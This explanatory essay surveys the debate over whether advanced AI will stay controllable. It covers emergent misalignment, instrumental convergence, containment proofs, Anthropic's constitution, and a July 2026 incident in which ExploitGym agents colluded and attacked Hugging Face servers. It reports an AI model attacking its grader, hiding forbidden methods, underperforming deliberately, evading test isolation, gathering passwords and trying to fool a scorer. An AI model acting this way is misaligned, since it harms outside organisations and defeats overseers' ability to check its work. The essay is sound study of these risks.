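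The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, is consistent with both sides' accounts. According to Cosmos Institute, Mythos was Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time, yet the card reports that it attacked another model that was grading its work. In rare cases it found an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. It also seems to have underperformed on a test to look less suspicious. Cosmos interprets this as what desperate professionals do under pressure rather than the pursuit of an alien goal. That may well be right, but Mythos can also find unknown security flaws in widely used software, which few professionals can do.

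Harm can increase even as the rate of misbehaviour falls. If the rate per task halves while people give AI ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold, and each may do more damage because the models are more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. All these assessments came before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

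### Emergent misalignment

If a little training can select a good character, it might also select a bad one. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it "emergent misalignment". They trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 programming exercises in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. The further-trained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the exercises.

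Training on secure code didn't have this effect. In the original tests, neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when users had asked for it for teaching purposes. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't seem to be the cause. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people insecure code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

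*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series, and alignment fell in all of them. However, it measured alignment with the same eight questions and used GPT-4o as the judge. The damage varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already had.

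Emergent misalignment fits the optimists' account of training quite well, since it supports the idea that models contain many characters and training selects among them. A model that generalises so broadly from bad examples may do the same from good ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples suppressed the misbehaviour, even when they came from a different subject. It warns that this might not work for other kinds of misalignment.

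The cure may be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight questions both normally and with an instruction to fill in a template that made the answer look like Python code.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, asked normally | Misaligned answers, with the code template |
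|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have passed all four models. The same thing happened when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. Training on 10,000 examples of good conduct after the insecure code didn't fully remove the problem either.

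Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and the remedies reduced misbehaviour overall. No developer would knowingly fill a fifth of a training set with sabotaged code, but real training data comes from many sources, and some of it probably rewards bad behaviour by accident. In these experiments, even a 5% share of insecure code left a hidden effect.

### The preferences of larger models

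Training may also give a model preferences that nobody chose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

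They then tested whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices. Their method assigns every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how much that value fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average value of 2, *y* has an average value of 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. When one set of values predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent.

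More capable models had more coherent preferences. For example, they were less likely to prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues report that some of the models' preferences weren't good, even though the models had already been through training meant to make them helpful and harmless. In some cases, models valued AIs above humans or were hostile to particular people.

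It is less clear that these answers reveal what a model would do. A person made to choose between two disasters has to name one, and that choice is weak evidence of what they would try to bring about. The models couldn't answer "neither" or "equally good", or explain themselves. Each question was asked with the options in both orders and the results were averaged, so a model that always picked "A" counted as indifferent, although it might have ignored the question. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' stated cultural preferences shifted considerably with the format of the question. The low rate of circular choices is hard to dismiss as noise, but there is more reason for caution about the particular values.

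Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences by retraining it to match the choices of a citizen assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. The experiment gives optimists some support too, because it suggests that developers may be able to correct a model's preferences if they look for them and agree on what the preferences should be.

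### What the default depends on

Even a strong default can depend on choices that people might not make. Leike writes that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. A government that wanted a ruthless model could train one, and thieves who stole a well-behaved model could retrain it. Cosmos Institute accepts that surprisingly little data can remove the later training. Its argument also applies only to systems that learn from human material, not to a system that learned almost everything by trial and error.

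Even with good data and good intentions, developers have so far needed to be able to tell when a model misbehaves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, doubts that they will keep this ability. He thinks well of current models, and would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection over what a typical human would want. But people can still read what these models do and recognise when it is wrong. Leike calls working with such models doing alignment "on easy mode", and agrees that nobody yet knows how to align systems whose actions people can't understand.

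Hubinger is most worried about training for long projects in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards an AI for gathering money and influence. With enough of it, he argues, the AI could become a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own, and most such agents would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes their goals. Rewarding good results would then no longer correct the AI. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and in late 2025 he wrote that developers had not yet done enough of this training to test it. He has lowered his estimate of the risk that learning to predict text produces a malign agent by itself, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

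In a reply to Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso argued that developers can proceed one step at a time. If today's model is aligned, it can help supervise a slightly smarter successor, which can then supervise the next. Developers can also learn from failures along the way, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and might work. He objected that a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to catch it and pass its goals on to its successor, leaving no visible failure to learn from. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to find problems. They also disagreed about whether the gap between successive models is growing, which would make each step harder. A third participant pointed out that this depends on how capability is measured, since the length of tasks that AI can complete grows exponentially while scores on some capability indices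 rise linearly.

Pope has argued against a related fear, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields but its good conduct doesn't carry over. His essay won a $50,000 prize from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. People who expect such a turn often cite human evolution, because humans quickly outgrew the pressures that had shaped them. Pope replies that humans advanced suddenly because they began to pass knowledge between generations, and that AI can't make the same leap because it already learns from that accumulated knowledge.

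An AI's good conduct could also erode gradually. In an essay for Redwood Research, Westover, Khandelwal and a co-author consider AI agents whose goals drift as they work. Developers correct the agents they catch, but those whose drift goes undetected keep running. Over many rounds, hidden misalignment becomes more common, even if no agent tries to hide it. Better detectors slow this process, but developers stay ahead only if they improve detectors faster than new kinds of drift evade them. The argument is theoretical, and how much real agents drift is an open question.

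### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton doesn't think people can rely on controlling AI or on its being benevolent by default. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail because systems much smarter than people would find ways round any restriction. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore proposed building something like a maternal instinct into AI, so that it would care about people even once it was far more powerful than them. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

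Hinton expected most such AIs to keep the instinct, because a mother who could switch off her concern for her child wouldn't want to. An AI's tendency to protect its goals makes a harmful AI hard to correct, but it would also help a caring AI keep its concern for people. Developers would have to get that concern right before the AI could resist changes, though, because an AI that cared about something slightly different would protect that just as firmly.

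LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own objective-driven AI. He suggested hard-wiring two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, and compared them to the instincts that animals evolved. His reply leaves out that Hinton had proposed care because he expected submission to fail. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the same conference that Hinton's framing was wrong and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if the engineering worked, because a mother makes most of her baby's decisions. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred to aim for cooperative relationships between people and AI. Hinton and LeCun agree that engineers would have to build in concern for people deliberately, but neither has shown how.

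## The views that loss of control is likely, or possible but avoidable

Many researchers expect that attempts to make AI care about people will fail, and that the resulting systems will get around any outside restraint. They think people will probably lose control of AI. Others think the danger is real but avoidable, and that its size depends on what companies and governments do. Both groups reject the assumptions that advanced AI will always be controllable or always be benevolent. They share some of their reasoning but disagree about how much it proves.

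### Instrumental convergence

The case for pessimism usually starts with instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he asked what harm a robot could do if its only goal were to win chess games. The robot would have a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, because it could not win any more games once unplugged. It would also have a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it search more positions, and to stop its designers from giving it a new goal, because it would then win less often at chess. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that a system will have them unless its designers deliberately counteract them. He left open whether designers can do so.

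Bostrom made the same point about intelligent agents in general. AIs with final goals as different as proving a theorem, selling shoes and cleaning up rivers would all do better with more money, more computers and no interruptions. A powerful enough AI could therefore come into conflict with people, who can switch it off and who use resources that it could use.

Growiec, who expects people to lose control, thinks all these intermediate goals would come with any goal a programmer might write down. He predicts that a superintelligence would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, and would eventually compete with people for electricity and minerals.

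### The best of four outcomes

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021). They describe an agent's goal by a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the agent's world. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

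Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, such as being switched off, while the right door lets the agent pick any of three other outcomes. If the values of the four outcomes to the agent are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. An agent that always gets what it values most will therefore go right with probability 3/4, even though its goal doesn't mention keeping options open. With *n* outcomes on the right, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes.

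The proof works by counting goals. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, each way being a different goal. The 4 is on the left in six of them and on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues guarantee only that at least half of the goals in such a set favour the larger group of outcomes. They argue that swapping the value on the left with one of those on the right turns a goal that favours the left into one that favours the right, so the goals that favour the left can't be in the majority. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), uses several such swaps to raise the guarantee to at least three-quarters in a toy example. It suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

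The result requires symmetries of this kind in the agent's environment. Turner and colleagues point out that these symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, since an agent that keeps running can usually reach more outcomes than one that has stopped. "Power" here means roughly the ability to reach a range of valuable outcomes, which is much weaker than power over people. For example, a hiker who stays near a crossroads has more power in this sense than one who walks down a dead end.

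### Trained goals are not random draws

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner explains that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. So the theorem is about how many possible goals favour an action, but developers don't pick a goal at random. If they reward an agent thousands of times for going through the left door, they may well get an agent that goes left, and the 18 arrangements that favour the right are then irrelevant.

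The figure of 3/4 also depends on the values being independent. If the three outcomes on the right are so alike that the agent always values them equally, the best outcome is on the right only half the time. Under real goals, similar outcomes usually have similar values. For example, someone who likes Bach's first cello suite will probably like the second.

The theorem would matter more if training often produced wrong goals more or less at random, because most of those goals would favour keeping options open. But the wrong goals aren't random either, since they come from particular features of the training. One has to study training to find out whether this makes power-seeking rarer than counting goals suggests, or more common, as Hubinger fears will happen if developers train AI to run companies.

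*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, accepts the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument but argues that much less follows from it than Bostrom thought. A rational agent with random desires is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. It is also biased towards choices that give it more options later, but this can conflict with leaving less to chance, because having more options makes the future less predictable. When a reader asked about one case, Gallow replied that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

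Gallow also asked anyone who objects to modeling an AI's desires as random to say which probabilities he should use instead. He was right to put the burden on them, since anyone who predicts that AI will seek power needs to say something about which goals AI will probably have.

Even the claim that agents protect their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting anything. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it offers limited reassurance about how machines will behave. A machine that scores plans by how many paperclips they lead to will give a low score to any plan in which it stops trying to make paperclips,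 whether or not doing otherwise would be irrational.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because people often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless they know what the agent wants. A million pounds is more useful than a million loyal followers for some purposes and less useful for others. The problem shrinks for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to how today's agents will behave but a better guide to how a superintelligence would, so finding only modest power-seeking today wouldn't be very reassuring.

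### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: power may be useful for many goals, agents with many different goals may pursue it, and they may pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses its own power. Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

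The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have some sympathy for this reply, and compare AI to nation-states. A state can seek power without wanting to destroy every rival, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of people abroad. The comparison may overstate how benevolent states are, since they also hold back because their rivals can retaliate. Colonial powers often behaved much worse towards peoples who couldn't.

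Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing a bank, so his reply works for an AI only if it has such values too. He therefore turns to the argument that AI will be misaligned. He grants that some misalignment is likely, but points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument requires much worse misalignment, such as an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else enough to outweigh everything people would lose.

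The usual examples of misaligned systems are less dramatic. One program, trained to keep the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, learned to put a bucket over its own head. A robot rewarded for the height of a red brick's top surface stood the brick on end instead of stacking it on a blue one. Another program, which had to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad argues that such failures depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions too well to make the same mistakes. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

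Thorstad is right that nobody has made a careful argument that leads from a bucket on the head to the end of humanity. His conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can predict what people would say about the plan, but a model with bad goals could give the same answer, as Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting implies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also far more sophisticated than the tomato program.

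In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Training rewards certain behaviour, they say, but only loosely determines what the resulting mind will want. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. They expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly strange wants, and they think a world full of healthy, free people is very unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them. Developers normally learn from failures, but they argue that this failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They call for an international halt, so they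 clearly think people can still avoid this outcome.

One reply is that an AI that cared about people even slightly could keep them alive while giving up very little, since the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that a man with that much won't give you $77 just because he can spare it. But he might if he cared about you a little, so the disagreement is about whether a trained AI would care about people slightly or not at all. Training on human writing makes at least some concern more likely than it would be in a random mind, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI would care about people's freedom as well as their survival.

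Growiec's argument depends more on timing. He thinks people will lose control when AI crosses any one of three thresholds: it becomes better than people at making and carrying out plans, it replaces human mental work that it used to complement, or it becomes able to improve itself. Ideally, people would stop developing AI just before that point until they could prove it was safe, but Growiec doesn't believe this can work, because nobody knows where the thresholds are. Whenever AI passes a test that experts proposed as a sign of general intelligence, people decide that the test meant little and propose a harder one.

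Growiec's worry about unmarked thresholds is a good one, but the claim that crossing any single threshold is enough for people to lose control is harder to believe. AI could replace people's mental work one occupation at a time, as calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, without any single moment at which people lost control. Growiec also expects one AI to take over rather than many, because software copies itself almost instantly and most large computers are connected to the internet, but he acknowledges that other experts worry more about a gradual decline involving many systems.

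### No universal test for harm

Some researchers think that mathematics rules out control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would stop, because mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists and still don't know. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and every input.

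Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmful programs would be such a procedure.

1. Suppose that a test called Harm always tells you correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful, such as opening a dam above a town.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
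4. So by applying Harm to the new program, you find out whether T finishes. T could be any program, which means that Harm solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

This proof is valid, but it only rules out a test that gives the right answer about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent a cautious engineer from refusing to run any program she hasn't proved safe, even though this means rejecting many harmless ones. In the example above, she would refuse to run the dam program without learning whether T finishes. The difficulty is making her rule permissive enough to approve something useful.

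Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But engineers can prove such properties of particular programs that they write with proof in mind, and they already do so for some software. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as an example.

One of their own examples, "busy beavers", illustrates the same point. These are tiny programs that leave as many marks as possible on a tape before they stop, and no general method can identify them. For programs with five internal states, the best known candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 about 40 others were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and checked its proof by computer. So people solved every case of that size without a general method. The problem is much harder with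 six states, where the record program in 2016 ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply about verified software. They say verification only works for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. They may be right, but this is a claim about what people will want to build and doesn't follow from the theorem. Engineers might also let an unverifiable AI design a chemical process, and put a small verified program between the AI and the factory. That program could easily enforce "never heat the tank above 200 degrees", but nobody knows how to write "never harm anyone" as precisely, and today's neural networks don't have a structure that makes such proofs easy. These serious problems would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

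### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a much wider claim, that nobody can ever fully control advanced AI. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | It stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. |
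| Implicit | It stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder. |
| Aligned | It guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. |
| Delegated | It doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good. |

Going down the table, the passenger gets more protection from their own bad orders but less say over where the car goes. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that no kind of control offers both complete safety and complete control. To show that even explicit control fails, he imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!", which the AI will disobey whether or not it tries to follow it.

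The trade-off is real, but the paradox proves very little. A machine can be permanently controllable without being able to carry out contradictory orders, just as an army can function although no soldier can obey the order "Disobey!" A machine confused by such an order may still have a working off switch. Yampolskiy allows that a compromise between control and autonomy could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He also accepts that engineers can fully verify a simple program, such as a tic-tac-toe player. He studies only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he demands 100% safety because one failure could end humanity. His proof therefore refutes perfect control. Whether imperfect control would be good enough depends on how likely failure is, which a paradox can't show.

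Yampolskiy has a better argument about the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before they spend years on it, and nobody has shown that superintelligence can be controlled. But nobody has shown that it can't be, either. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. He also quotes Yudkowsky, perhaps the most famous pessimist in the field, who says that when he calls safe AI "impossible" he only means "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable but that people will run out of time. With 200 years and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances.

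Yampolskiy also reproduces a simpler and more troubling argument than the one from the halting problem. Suppose someone builds an AI and proves it safe. Someone else could copy the program, remove the safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. This is a good reason to doubt that people will control *every* future AI, even if they know how to control one. The argument assumes that the second person can get the program and enough computers to run it, which security and law might prevent, at least for a while.

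On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, 2024), Yampolskiy said that controlling superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more. He expects people to keep up with AI's dangers for a while but not indefinitely.

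Comparing lasting AI safety to a perpetual motion machine assumes that lasting safety is impossible, which is what the comparison is supposed to prove. Perpetual motion machines would break the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a law that rules out lasting safety. Requiring zero bugs is also too strict, because safety only has to prevent failures that people can't recover from. Lasting safety is possible in principle if the risk of such a failure falls fast enough. If the risk stays at 2% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is only about 13%. If it starts at 2% and halves each year, the chance of never having one is about 96%.

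Yampolskiy would answer that the risk will rise because AI keeps changing. In another version of the comparison, which *Designing for perpetual control* quotes, he says people would need a guarantee that each new iteration is as safe as the one before. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because the results of a safety test on one version may not hold for the next. It is a reason to expect that control will be difficult to maintain, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

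### Amodei's middle view

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei rejects both the claim that AI can't turn on people and the claim that it must. He imagines advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million inhabitants who think far faster than people. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on whether it would make that choice.

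People who say loss of control can't happen argue that developers train AI to do what humans ask, so, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has no source of dangerous impulses. Amodei answers that companies have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and that training a model is more like growing something than building it. He says the pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as a proof. He thinks they assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models have a wide range of humanlike motives. Training can also teach a model how to go about its work, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that power would be useful.

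Amodei replaces the argument from instrumental convergence with a looser one, which doesn't require a model to calculate that power is useful. He argues that AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be persistent and coherent, some will be destructive, and a very capable system whose behaviour is all three could threaten everyone. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat all the other players.

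One of his examples shows how odd these failures can be. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training tasks but left ways to cheat. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a bad person, and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help the researchers understand the tasks. Cheating then no longer conflicted with being good. The solution was easy, but it is hard to imagine anyone predicting the need for it. Because the experiment used real training tasks, it also weakens the objection that researchers only find misconduct when they set a trap for the model.

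Amodei doesn't think good AI systems will reliably keep bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same fault could affect most of them. He doesn't trust testing before release either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it believe it wasn't being tested, it behaved worse. Leike's result for Opus 4.5 suggested the opposite. The two experiments used different methods, and their results suggest that nobody yet knows how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the tests.

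He proposes better training, better methods for looking inside models, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and laws. He wants to begin with laws that make companies report what they find, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and to add stricter rules if stronger evidence appears. He thinks humanity's chances are good if people act decisively. As the head of Anthropic, he has an obvious interest in the view that the danger is serious but responsible developers can manage it, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to check his evidence carefully.

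The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats the outcome as open. Bengio and his colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait for proof. The report is more cautious than Amodei's essay and predates the attack on Hugging Face.

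### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is an attempt to act on the view that loss of control is possible but avoidable. Amodei explains that it mostly describes the kind of person the company wants Claude to be instead of listing rules, in the hope that good character will carry over to situations nobody has foreseen. He set the goal that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against the spirit of the constitution.

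The constitution aims to give Claude good character, but it also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development, and to put this ahead of its broader ethical judgement. Claude may object openly and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction. Anthropic reasons that its training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude. Support for oversight would then let people repair the damage, while good values should lead Claude to treat people decently even if it stopped supporting oversight.

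How much this double protection helps depends on whether the two parts tend to fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%, but if the two always fail together, it is 10%. Anthropic instils both through the same training, and emergent misalignment shows that a narrow fault in training can spread widely. The chance that both fail is therefore probably well above what it would be if the failures were independent.

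The two parts can also conflict. Claude might believe that its overseers were about to do something terrible, and a person of good character might resist them in that situation. Anthropic asks Claude to support oversight even then, whether or not Claude agrees with the argument for it. Some people will find this troubling, because a possibly good agent would have to give way to a company that may be wrong. Others will doubt that it can work, because Soares and his colleagues found it hard to make precisely defined goals compatible with correction. Anthropic is betting that a language model's character is less rigid than such goals.

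### Criticism from both sides

Pessimists can accept most of Amodei's observations and still reject his optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a jumble of strange preferences rather than one narrow goal, and argue that it would still be unlikely to put human welfare first. Amodei would have to reply that the jumble comes from human writing and so contains a good deal of concern for people. Pessimists also object to his remedies, which mostly consist of finding faults and fixing them. This works only if people survive the faults they find, and Amodei himself expects that a more capable AI could hide its actions and that some traps in training may become evident only when it is too late.

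Amodei says that he doesn't need a specific story of how things would go wrong, only the observation that capable, coherent and poorly controlled systems could be dangerous. Sceptics object that an argument without such a story is hard to refute but gives little idea of how large the danger is. Thorstad's challenge to the pessimists also applies here, because getting from strange behaviour in a test to the defeat of humanity requires a separate argument. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that three of Amodei's four remedies deal mainly with the model and the company that makes it, while much of the protection they have in mind comes from limiting what the model can access.

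Amodei could reply that people can take precautions without knowing exactly how large a danger is. But precautions require money and time, and his own account of the industry gives reasons to doubt that companies will take enough of them. He writes that competition will make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on these problems, and that he worries most about the least responsible companies, which also fight hardest against regulation.

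## Evidence on whether present AI systems act on their own

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were taking. The companies and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, which draw on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. This reasoning gives some idea of what they were trying to do, though it may not match what produced their actions.

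### Four explanations of an unauthorised act

An AI may do something that nobody authorised for at least four reasons. It may have a goal of its own, which it would also pursue in other tasks. It may be pursuing the task people gave it, but by means they would not have allowed. It may be imitating something it has read, such as a story about a rebellious machine. Or people may have made a mistake, such as setting an impossible task or telling the AI that real computers were simulated.

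Suppose a delivery driver cuts across someone's garden. He may have a grudge against the owner, be desperate to arrive on time, be copying a film, or have a map that wrongly shows a road there. He flattens the same flowers whatever the reason. More than one explanation can also apply, since a wrong map explains how he got to the garden but not why he kept going once he saw the flower beds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

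ExploitGym tests hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents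 involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack began with tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the flaw named in the task. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automatic scorer would inspect their records and reject flags obtained this way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find clues about it on Hugging Face's servers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

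METR used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain passwords or access that might be useful later | 66 |
| To look around for opportunities | 44 |
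| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

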